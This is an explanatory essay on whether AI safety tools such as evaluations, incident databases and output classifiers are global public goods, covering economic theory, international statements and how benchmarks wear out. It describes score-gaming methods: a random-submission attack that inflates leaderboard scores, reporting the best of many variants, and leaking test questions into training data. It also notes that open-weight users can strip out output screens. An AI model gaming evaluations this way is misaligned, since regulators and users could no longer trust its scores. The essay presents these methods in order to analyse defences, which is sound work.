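# Whether shared AI safety infrastructure is a global public good, and what developers would owe if it is

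## What is a global public good, and what is shared AI safety infrastructure?

In economics, a public good is something, such as a street sign, that many people can use at once without using it up and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A global public good benefits people in most countries, as a stable climate does. Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of the tools and information that people share to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. It includes structured tests of what an AI system can do, records of AI failures, and software that checks AI outputs for dangerous content. Developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, build much of it, and governments, universities and non-profit groups also contribute.

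Researchers and international bodies now often call AI safety a global public good. Economists expect markets to supply too little of public goods, so anyone who accepts the label has reason to ask who should pay for it.

The term "global public good" is easy to misread as "good for the public" or "provided by the state". *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* (Ress, 2013) collects the definitions that the main contributors to the debate have used. Two of them, Francisco Sagasti and Keith Bezanson, complained in 2001 that people were stretching the term to cover any good international outcome, and that the confusion could misdirect scarce money.

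### Four kinds of goods

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from the benefit at reasonable cost. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory its modern form in 1954, though he traced it to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. His definition covered only non-rivalry, under which each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption", as quoted by Murray Rothbard, a critic of the whole idea, in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. Later textbooks added non-excludability. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2024), in *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, note that exclusion can fail for technical, political or economic reasons, so a good counts as non-excludable even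 where exclusion is possible but would cost more than it saved.

Crossing the two properties gives four boxes.

| | Someone can shut others out | Nobody can shut others out at reasonable cost |
|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
| **One party's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a subscription television channel | Public good: a street sign |

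Bread poses no special problem, since bakers can simply sell it, but the goods in the other boxes do. Boats overfish the open sea because another crew will catch whatever one crew leaves. The television channel can collect fees, but it wastefully turns away viewers it could serve at no extra cost. It is hard to get anyone to put up the street sign, because people can read it whether or not they paid. Economists use the term free-riding for taking the benefit of a good while leaving others to pay for it.

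Few real goods are purely public or purely private. James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, calls the orthodox definition of a public good highly restrictive, since it requires that the good be equally available to every member of the community. A motorway that is non-rival at three in the morning can be thoroughly rival by eight. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, treat both rivalry and excludability as matters of degree for large language models, the AI systems that produce text. Their measure of non-rivalry is q\*/(q\* + Q), where Q is the number of users and q\* is the load at which the service becomes congested. The measure is close to one when there are few users and falls to one half when Q reaches q\*. They treat excludability as something the owner chooses with profit in mind. On their scale of openness, Qwen, a model under a permissive licence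 that anyone can download, scores 1.00, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which users can reach only through their owners' services, score 0.30 each. The exact scores are unreliable because they depend on the proxies Zhang and Zhang chose (licence terms, prices, free tiers), but owners do control how excludable their models are.

Law, as well as owners, can determine whether people are excluded from a good. Scott Barrett, an economist, points out in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that an enforced licence system would end open access to a fishery, but that international law prevents this on the high seas. Any number of people can use a formula at once, but a patent can stop them. Kaul and colleagues concede that there is often good reason for this, because inventors who expect no reward invent less. Policy can also widen access, as when states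 make basic schooling free and compulsory even though schools could turn children away.

Kaul and colleagues therefore use two definitions. A good is potentially public if it is non-rival, non-excludable or both, and it is public in fact if it is open to all, even if its owner or the law could have restricted access. Barrett uses a stricter definition, under which access to a public good cannot be closed, so he considers a fishery related to public goods but not one itself.

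The difference matters for something like a test suite that a developer could have sold but released online for free. On the looser view, it is simply public. On the stricter view, it was excludable until its release and became a public good afterwards, because copies had spread and the developer could no longer recall them. A free online service is different because its owner can shut it down at any time. It seems sensible to classify a thing by its current status, and to ask separately who made it freely available and whether they could restrict access again.

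### How much of a public good is enough

With bread, each buyer compares the price of one more loaf with what that loaf is worth to the buyer alone. That works, because nobody else will eat it. One more unit of a non-rival good serves everybody at once, so its worth to society is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Samuelson's condition says that supply is efficient when this sum equals the cost of the last unit:

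MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, or the value to that person of one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of producing it. Society should produce another unit as long as the sum on the left exceeds MC, because that unit adds more value than it uses up. Once the sum falls below MC, society is producing too much. A party that acts alone counts only its own benefit, so it buys until MBᵢ = MC. Since its own benefit is a fraction of the sum, it stops too early.

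Suppose a suite of tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems costs $10 million to build. It is worth $3 million to each of ten developers and $70 million to everyone else combined, for a total of $100 million. Nobody builds it, because a developer acting alone would spend $10 million for a $3 million benefit. In Barrett's general form of this problem, which covers goods that either exist or do not, the total benefit exceeds the cost, but the cost exceeds the largest benefit to any single party.

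The ten could split the cost. Each would pay $1 million and come out $2 million ahead, but each would gain $3 million if the other nine paid instead. Four is the smallest number that could cover the bill and still gain. Each of the four would pay $2.5 million for something worth $3 million to it, and each of the six that stayed out would gain six times as much as each that paid. The $70 million, spread over eight billion people, comes to less than a cent each, which is too little for anyone to organise a campaign over. A government could tax its citizens to collect their share, but no world government exists to do the same for everyone, which is Barrett's main reason for thinking global public goods are harder to supply than national ones.

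Goods like the one in the example do sometimes get built. If one developer valued the suite at $12 million, it would build the suite alone, and the other nine would benefit without contributing. Barrett thinks that even when no single party has enough reason to build an all-or-nothing good, it will probably get built once the parties coordinate. His example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund jointly. How far this holds for AI safety depends on how developers actually behave.

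Samuelson's condition also determines how big the suite should be. If each additional set of tests costs $10 million, a second set that adds $12 million of benefit across everyone is worth having, but a third that adds only $8 million is not.

Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states the rule only for taxes that do not distort people's choices. Real taxes do, so a dollar of public money costs society somewhat more than a dollar, though not enough more to erase a tenfold margin like the one above. Measurement is a worse problem. Nobody can observe the $70 million, and people who expect to pay according to their stated benefit will understate it. Rothbard objects that some people do not want the good at all, remarking that robbers hardly desire defence against robbery. But a good can be non-rival even if some people do not want it, and the sum of benefits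 can include negative values. A developer whose model does badly on a public test, for example, may well put a negative value on that test.

### What "global" adds

Kaul and colleagues define global public goods as goods whose benefits extend to all countries, people and generations, a standard they admit is demanding. Under their looser definition, a good must benefit more than one group of countries and not discriminate against any population group or generation. A practical threshold between the two is that the benefits reach people in most countries.

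Under either version, a good's benefits are judged across social groups and generations as well as countries. A medical database that doctors in every capital can read, but that benefits only the educated middle class, would meet the test for countries but not the one for social groups. Unlimited antibiotic use would fail the test for generations, because it would help people now living but leave their grandchildren with resistant bacteria.

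Kaul and Ronald Mendoza, in the Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?*, argue that few goods are global by nature, as the ozone layer is. Most other global goods are national goods that governments have joined together. For example, agreements between states linked national postal services into a system that carries letters anywhere in the world. Whether a good is global therefore depends largely on policy, as does whether it is public.

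Definitions also differ on whether a good's benefits must actually reach people or only be able to reach them. Ress quotes the summary report of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, which counted benefits that all states and peoples could "in principle" consume. Kaul's definition concerns benefits that people actually receive. A free test suite that only a well-equipped laboratory can run would easily meet the Task Force's definition but might not meet Kaul's. Kaul and Mendoza also distinguish between using a good and controlling it. Everyone may live with a good's effects while a handful of parties decide what it will be, which they regard as a common defect of global public goods.

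### How contributions add up

In the Samuelson model, the amount of the good is the sum of everyone's contributions, so it does not matter who contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules for combining contributions are possible and have different consequences.

- **Summation:** the level of the good is the total of all contributions. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, since a tonne less is a tonne less wherever it comes from.
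- **Weakest-link:** the level is the smallest contribution. Barrett's clearest example is the eradication of a disease, which a single country can defeat by failing to stamp the disease out at home.
- **Best-shot:** the level is the largest contribution. Once Jonas Salk had a working polio vaccine, a worse vaccine from someone else added nothing.

Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more severe under the best-shot rule. Intuitively, a contributor to a weakest-link good that cuts its effort below the others' shrinks the whole good by that amount and shares in the loss. Under the best-shot rule, all but one party can stop work without reducing the good, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else.

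Barrett is more optimistic about best-shot goods. In his polio example, the United States alone stood to gain more from a vaccine than the research would cost, so American money paid for the research and the rest of the world got the knowledge. The two views are compatible. One motivated party can be enough to get a best-shot good made, but that party will consider only its own benefit when deciding how good to make it, and if no party is motivated enough, the good may not be made at all. Barrett also warns that a country willing to contribute to a weakest-link good may lack the means. Some poor countries could not eliminate smallpox on their own. Outside help of about $100 million made up the shortfall, for a benefit to the world of about $1.35 billion a year.

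Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the three rules to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They place joint work on assessment standards under summation, basic safety monitoring in every jurisdiction under weakest-link, and technical breakthroughs, such as methods for proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified, under best-shot. Standards fit summation a little awkwardly, because a standard gains its value from many parties using the same one, and ten rival standards do not add up to a better one. A pool of failure reports fits summation better, at least as long as each report describes something new.

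### Evaluations, incident data and output screening

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, a program gives the system a list of questions, marks the replies against an answer key and reports a percentage. More elaborate evaluations give the system a computer and a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. "Sharing an evaluation" can mean sharing the questions, the marking software, the experts' time, access to the system under test or the results, and each of these can be shared or withheld separately. Testers sometimes keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train their systems on them, and an evaluation kept secret in this way is called a held-out test. Developers and private testers run evaluations, and a number of governments have also set up bodies to test advanced systems. These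 bodies are usually called AI safety institutes, though their official names vary.

Incident data covers incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, and near misses, in which it nearly did. A useful report describes which system was involved, what it was doing, what happened, how someone noticed the problem and what fixed it. A single report mostly helps the people whose system failed, while a large collection lets others see that the same fault has appeared in several companies' products or that a rare failure is becoming more common. To build such a collection, people have to agree on a common format, check the reports and remove duplicates. Developers and the businesses that use their models have the raw information, but they may not want to publicize their failures.

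Output screening automatically checks what an AI system produces and blocks or flags dangerous content. Commonly, a smaller second model called a classifier reads the draft answer and estimates how likely it is to contain, for example, instructions for making a nerve agent. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer or alerts a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous material but also blocks more harmless answers, such as help with chemistry homework. To build a screen, developers need written rules about what counts as dangerous and many examples of dangerous and harmless text, labeled by experts. They can share the rules, the examples and the finished classifier separately. Running a shared classifier still takes computing power for every answer. Anyone can run and alter an open-weight model, because its parameters are public, so a user can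 leave the screen out.

### The final good and the means to it

People value these tests, records and screens as a means to what they ultimately want, a lower risk of harm from AI. The World Health Organization makes the same distinction in health between final public goods, which are outcomes, and intermediate ones, which contribute to outcomes. Its definition, which Ress reproduces, counts the eradication of polio as final and the International Health Regulations, which aim to stop diseases at borders, as intermediate.

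A final good and the means of producing it can be different kinds of good. A dose of polio vaccine is a private good, because if one child gets it another does not, and a clinic can refuse to give it. The knowledge of how to make the vaccine is non-rival, but its owner may be able to patent it or keep it secret. A world without polio is a public good in the fullest sense. Although all three belong to one campaign, the fact that eradication is a public good does not make the doses public goods.

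Blomquist and colleagues avoid the equivalent argument about AI, which people make rather easily, by distinguishing the core good from the tools that supply it. The tools, they say, "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous". They add that the tools may not be shared because some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, and competing states do not like to give capability away. They consider testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content and procedures for responding to incidents fairly easy to separate from such gains. But they consider evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning hard to separate, so even evaluations differ in this respect.

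"Lower risk from AI" also covers both global and local goods. If fewer people can get an AI system's help in starting a pandemic, everyone on earth is a little safer, and no country could keep that safety to itself. If a bank repairs a faulty lending model, the benefit goes to the bank and its applicants. Blomquist and colleagues observe that many current safety problems appear first at a local or regional level. A test that catches only the bank's kind of fault contributes to a local good, even if anyone in the world can download the test for free.

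## Who calls AI safety a global public good, and in what sense?

Between July and September 2024, four groups of scientists, academics and officials called something related to AI a global public good. The things they described ranged from protection against catastrophe to AI itself.

People who call AI safety a global public good may be doing any of three things. They may be claiming that it meets the economic definition, which is either true or false. They may be demanding that everyone have access to it, a demand that whoever controls it can grant or refuse. Or they may be appealing to governments to cooperate, in which case "common interest" would work about as well. One sentence can do all three, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would count against it.

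The everyday phrase "the public good", meaning the public interest, adds to the confusion. Economists write about "a public good", so the choice of "a" or "the" usually shows which sense is meant. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), former presidents, Nobel laureates and AI leaders urge governments to protect their citizens, and that request doesn't depend on non-rivalry. Neither does the hope that AI developments "will serve the global public good", which appears in *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about Singapore's work.

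### The statements of 2024

The most direct statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part in the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), reports that the participants concentrated on how to enforce "red lines", limits that AI development should not cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) states that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

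That reason supports only the "global" part of the definition, and the scientists did not discuss rivalry or exclusion. But safety from the risks they had in mind, loss of human control and malicious use on a catastrophic scale, is still a public good in the economic sense, because no country could keep the benefit of reducing either risk to itself.

The description of AI safety as a global public good does not automatically apply to the measures the scientists proposed. They wanted states to agree on emergency plans, including model registration and incident reporting. They wanted developers to make a quantitative case that a system is safe before deploying any model above a set level of capability. They also wanted independent research on how to verify developers' and states' claims, paid for by funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and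 development. To get states to comply, they suggested making market access conditional on meeting global standards. This is a sensible answer to free-riding, because countries can keep a free-rider's companies out of their markets even though they can't keep it from benefiting from a safer world.

Blomquist and colleagues interpret the Venice scientists as saying that safety protocols and verification mechanisms are themselves the public good. That goes further than the scientists' text, in which the good is AI safety and the protocols are ways to achieve it.

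Two weeks later, at the United Nations (UN) headquarters in New York, Bengio co-sponsored another declaration with Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and technology policy. According to Mila (2024), the AI institute that Bengio directed, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its point headed "Fostering AI as a global public good" concerns AI systems that benefit humanity and help to improve health and education. GZERO Media also described AI as the public good in its headline, *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. Blomquist and colleagues instead say that the declaration identifies scientific knowledge as the public good, as its title might suggest.

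One fosters or makes something that does not yet exist, so this is an aim rather than a description. It would not accurately describe much of today's AI, because the owners of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all shut users out. One of the signatories, James Manyika, was a senior vice president at Google, and he presumably did not see signing as a commitment to give Gemini away. The aim can also conflict with the one from Venice, because giving more people access to a model spreads its benefits but can raise the risk of misuse if those people can remove the safeguards.

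*Governing AI for Humanity*, a report published the same month by the UN's own High-Level Advisory Body on AI, came closer to an economic claim. It argued that pooling scientific knowledge worldwide allows "joint investment in a global public good" and overcomes duplicated effort, in a passage quoted by Blomquist and colleagues. Published findings are non-rival, so funding them once is cheaper than funding them again in every country. The report recommended an international scientific panel to pool this knowledge, which the UN has since set up. It also recommended an exchange for AI standards, a network to train people and a global fund for AI. Blomquist and colleagues also count institutional capacity and infrastructure among the report's public goods, but these fit the economic definition less well, because money the fund gives to one country is not available to another.

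The earliest of the four statements came from China, where researchers released a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Shanghai Jiao Tong University hosts the report. Blomquist and colleagues, who seem to include two of its authors, Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, say it treats the ability to govern AI as the public good. Their precedents are aviation and nuclear safety, where countries learn from one another's rules. A regulator in Nairobi can copy a rule that worked in Shanghai without using it up, but an inspector enforcing that rule in Shanghai can't work in Nairobi at the same time.

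### Looking for AI's version of clean air

Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen authors from universities and policy institutes in several countries, published their analysis of these statements in March 2025. To find out whether AI has an equivalent of clean air or freedom from disease, something simple that could rally people to collective action, they broke down three established global public goods and then AI. The table below condenses their entries for the three established goods and for the version of the AI good they take from the Venice statement.

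| Area | Core good | What it frees people from | Why nobody can be excluded | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climate** | Stable environment | Climate disasters, scarcity | All countries share the atmosphere | Agreements to cut emissions |
| **Peace** | Stability and security | War, systemic violence | Conflict in one region affects others | Peacekeeping, arms control, early warning |
| **Health** | Conditions for human health | Pandemics | Diseases cross borders | Medical knowledge, health systems, early warning |
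| **AI (technical safety)** | Safe, controllable AI systems | Uncontrolled AI, catastrophic failures | Standards can be shared; safety benefits cross borders | Safety assessments, verification, emergency response |

They list seven candidates for the global public good in AI. Four correspond to the statements of 2024: technical safety, scientific understanding, governance capabilities, and the infrastructure for developing AI. Participants at a December 2024 workshop suggested the other three: human agency, a commons of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests.

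The column on exclusion is the weak part of the comparison. The climate entry is a physical fact, but many of the AI entries are possibilities or hopes: technical standards "can be shared globally", knowledge "can be openly accessed", and basic AI capabilities are "available to all". Most things that can be shared can also be withheld. Many standards bodies, for instance, charge for copies of their standards. In the AI row, only the safety benefits that cross borders are non-excludable.

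Blomquist and colleagues conclude that AI has no single equivalent of clean air. They propose three layers of goods instead.

- **Technical:** AI systems that are safe and reliable, along with open-source evaluation tools, testing frameworks and safety protocols. Unlike clean air, people have to build these and then maintain them.
- **Knowledge:** scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. The authors leave open whether this is a public good in its own right or only a means to safety, as medical knowledge is a means to health. A few institutions and regions hold most of the expertise needed to use it.
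- **Institutional:** frameworks for governing AI and procedures for responding to incidents. Organisations can adapt these to local conditions without making them less effective, but the specialists needed to run them may be in short supply.

The layers show how much the phrase can cover, but they are less useful for deciding what is a public good, because each layer contains several kinds of good. The technical layer, for example, includes both the safety of AI systems, which people want for its own sake, and testing frameworks, which are only a means to safety and which a developer can keep to itself. We can't tell from a thing's place in the technical layer whether it is rival or whether its owner can exclude others.

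The paper does not choose among the framings, and says its analysis is "not meant to express a definitive opinion about which framing is best". This may have been the only position available to its sixteen authors, who state that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. It is also reasonable for a paper meant to set a research agenda. But it means that nobody can cite the paper as having established that evaluations or incident databases are public goods. The paper lists how far testing frameworks are public goods among the questions that still need research.

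### "International public goods" in Chinese diplomacy

Chinese officials usually say "international public good", and they usually apply the term to AI, not to AI safety. The World AI Conference of July 2025 released an action plan on AI governance that begins with the phrase, but English translations differ. In Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI is "an international public good that benefits mankind". In another translation, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI "can also be" one. The first wording is false of any model whose owner can cut users off, and the second is probably true but commits nobody to anything.

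Later statements have mostly been about what ought to happen. China's president, Xi Jinping, told an industry fair in September 2025 that AI should be an international public good (Cao, Tan and Deng, 2025, *Global cooperation in AI highlighted*). In May 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, said he hoped it would "become" one, and added that AI must not be "a game only for the rich countries and the wealthy" (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese envoy calls for promoting AI for greater good*).

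This is a demand for openness, made during a dispute over access. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the Biden administration moved in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology abroad, which they think may undermine the idea of AI as a global public good. AI is excludable to the extent that such restrictions work. A Chinese official could accept that and still object to the restrictions, because demanding openness only makes sense if somebody can shut others out.

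In July 2026 Xi Jinping used the phrase in a slightly different sense. China is "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI", he said in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). As evidence he listed a governance initiative, a UN resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, an action plan, and a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. He seems to use the term for roughly anything useful that one state offers to others. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, and said 30 countries would be able to use a Chinese weather-warning system. Valuable as these may be, a place on a course is a private good, since two people cannot take the same seat, and the warning system is closer to a club good if China decides which 30 countries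 get it.

### The appeal for cooperation

Nathan Gardels's essay on the Venice meeting, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, begins with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear war. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped to organise the meeting. The comparison fits if the main purpose of the Venice statement was to have Chinese and Western scientists sign the same text. The scientists themselves asked states to cooperate on AI safety, separately from their competition over AI capabilities.

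An appeal like this does not need an economic definition, but people tend to support it with a claim that sounds like economics. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said in PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own." The Manhattan signatories had written much the same two years earlier: "No single country or organization can address these challenges alone."

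Guo's claim does not follow from AI safety being a global public good. A single country can supply a best-shot good, as the United States did with the polio vaccine. The claim is true of weakest-link goods, and so perhaps of some parts of AI safety, but anyone who makes it has to say which parts. It is also unclear whether the label helps bring governments together, which is another question Blomquist and colleagues list for research.

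Later appeals have been more specific. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most advanced AI.

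It is much easier to say what kind of good these things are than what kind "AI safety" is. Altman also asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could tell one another about new vulnerabilities. Those channels would have to be a club good, because attackers could read open ones.

### From a description to a demand

Blomquist and colleagues write in their introduction that calling AI safety a global public good would imply that the knowledge, measures and practices behind it "be universally accessible, non-excludable, and beneficial to all". This turns an economic claim into a demand, because it treats non-excludability as something safety measures ought to have. Under the definition they give on the next page, it is a property that a good either has or lacks.

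Suppose someone relied on that sentence to argue that a developer must publish its tests of whether a model can help to make biological weapons. The argument would go like this:

1. A lower risk of man-made pandemics is a global public good.
2. Global public goods are open to all.
3. The tests help to lower the risk, so the tests must be open to all.

In the second step, "open to all" describes the lower risk, which nobody could withhold, but in the conclusion it means that the tests should be open to all, and the developer can easily withhold those. The premises can therefore be true even if the conclusion is false. For example, the eradication of smallpox is about as pure a global public good as there is, yet governments protect it by keeping the last known samples of the virus in two guarded laboratories.

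A better argument for openness starts from non-rivalry. It is wasteful to shut out a user who costs nothing and does no harm. This is a good reason to publish a standard form for incident reports, for example, but not a test that contains detailed questions about how to make a pathogen more infectious, because some of the extra users could do a great deal of harm. The argument also assumes that somebody will still pay to produce the thing once it is free. Later in their paper, Blomquist and colleagues accept limits on universal access, suggesting that developers and states might share some safety advances only through trusted intermediaries, or under rules that keep sensitive technical details private.

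## Does a shared safety test lose its value when everyone uses it?

The software that runs a test keeps its value however many people use it, and so do written accounts of how to test well. Copying the test questions does no harm by itself, but once a developer trains a model on them, that model's score partly reflects memorization. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then whoever holds the test can decide who takes it.

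| Part of an evaluation | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can its owner shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software that runs tests** | No | Not after release | Public good |
| **Published methods** | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| **Published question set** | Copying does no harm, but training on it does | Not after publication | Common-pool resource |
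| **Held-out test** | A little, because scores give away information | Yes | Club good that slowly wears out |

### Software and methods

The clearest public good in AI testing is probably Inspect, a free toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, Inspect's datasets hold the prompts and target answers, its solvers put the prompts to the model, and its scorers mark the replies and add up the results. The institute released Inspect in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, alter and pass on the code, so the institute can no longer stop anyone from using it.

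In the UK government's announcement, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped Inspect would be "a building block" for other institutes and researchers. It seems to have become one. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because some of Inspect's features would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, another testing group, built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too. One group's use of Inspect doesn't leave less of it for the others. If anything, wide use has improved it, since more than 240 people have contributed code and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations.

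The Playbook does the same for methods. It explains how to run untrusted code safely, how to keep track of calls to model providers and how to host very large models. UK AISI observes that every team attempting serious evaluation has tended to work all this out from scratch. Readers of the Playbook still need computers, staff and access to a model, which are mostly private goods.

### How reuse makes scores less reliable

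A published question set is an unusual common-pool resource because a developer that trains on it spoils it only for its own models, whereas a boat that catches a fish takes it from every other boat. The loss falls on the customers and regulators who rely on those models' scores. Posting the answers online does more damage, because many developers collect training data from the web.

A test can also wear out while its questions stay secret. Suppose a test has n questions, drawn at random from a large pool. A model's score is an estimate of its true score, the share of the whole pool that it would get right, and the luck of the draw makes the two differ. If somebody fixes k models before anyone has seen any results, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of the k scores is within ε of the true score, where

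ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

This follows from an inequality that *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance that one model's score is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k scores is off by more than ε is at most k times that bound. Setting 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 for a hundred and 8.0 for ten thousand. Keeping the limit at 4.3 points for a hundred models would take about 2,250 questions. So the test would lose little accuracy if every developer in the world used it on one finished model.

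But developers test a version, look at the score, change something and test again. The new version then depends on the test questions through the earlier score, so the formula no longer applies.

Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions and a secret answer key. A cheat submits k answer sheets filled in at random. Each gets about half the answers right, some slightly more by luck. The cheat keeps the sheets that scored at least half and takes their majority answer to each question. On average, the kept sheets agree with the key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The resulting sheet beats 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), but it would do no better than chance on new questions.

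To hold that error steady, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to the number of submissions, so a hundred submissions would need a hundred times as many questions as one. If the models were fixed in advance, they would need 2.25 times as many. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on the scoring rule of Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions. They used 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score soon became badly inflated, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to chance.

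A developer can also inflate its score by testing many versions and reporting the best. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one leading developer tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer.

### Giving away less with each score

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best. This hides small lucky gains, so the cheat has almost nothing to combine. The error is at most of order (ln(k)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions, k.

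Ordinary use may do much less damage than the attack. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest with 200 teams, the ranking barely changed, because the teams had hardly overfitted, which means adapting to the particular questions instead of the subject. They suggest the teams overfitted so little because people who use a test only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

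The Ladder suits a contest better than a safety check, because it tracks the best result so far. A regulator needs to know how the current model does, especially if it does worse than the last one. Sharing also weakens the guarantee. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed to maintain it grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten developers that pooled their results would be like one participant with ten accounts, and could need ten times as many questions.

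Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, have a different solution, a reusable holdout. The developer gets a practice set to use as it likes, while a second set of similar questions stays hidden. An algorithm called Thresholdout then answers the developer's queries, such as what share of the questions a model gets right:

1. It works out the answer on both sets and compares them.
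2. If the two are close, it returns the practice result. The developer could have calculated that alone, so it learns only that the sets agree.
3. If they are far apart, the developer has overfitted to the practice set. Thresholdout returns the hidden result with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

It also adds noise to the cut-off between "close" and "far apart", so nobody can work out the hidden answers by probing the boundary. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the number of corrections it can give grows only with roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) highlights this limit on corrections and proposes an alternative.

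Developers that share a hidden set are rivals for its budget, since a careless one can use up corrections that the others needed. Whoever runs the test could give each developer its own allowance, much as fishery regulators give boats quotas.

Both methods assume that the questions are a random sample, which is seldom true of questions that experts write by hand. More importantly, they limit only what a developer learns from its scores. They offer no protection once a developer has the questions themselves, and with most commercial models the developer receives the questions as soon as somebody runs the test, because the model runs on the developer's servers.

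### Leaked questions and faulty ones

Test questions often leak into models' training data. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of this in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), also cited there, found that such leaks inflate scores, more so for larger models.

When a test's questions leak, the test loses value through use. A question can also be faulty from the start, which would spoil the test even if only one person ever took it. That is a failure of upkeep and needs a different remedy. The most detailed recent evidence on both problems comes from programming and mathematics tests. These are not safety tests in a narrow sense, but OpenAI says that tracking coding progress is part of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

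SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden checks determine whether the change works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems. It abandoned the test in February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

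OpenAI audited 138 problems for faults, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. The most common defect was a check that required details the task had never mentioned. In one case, the hidden checks required a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI picked ones that a model had struggled with.

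To check for leaks, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The result shows that all three models had seen some of the material in training, but not how many points this added to their scores.

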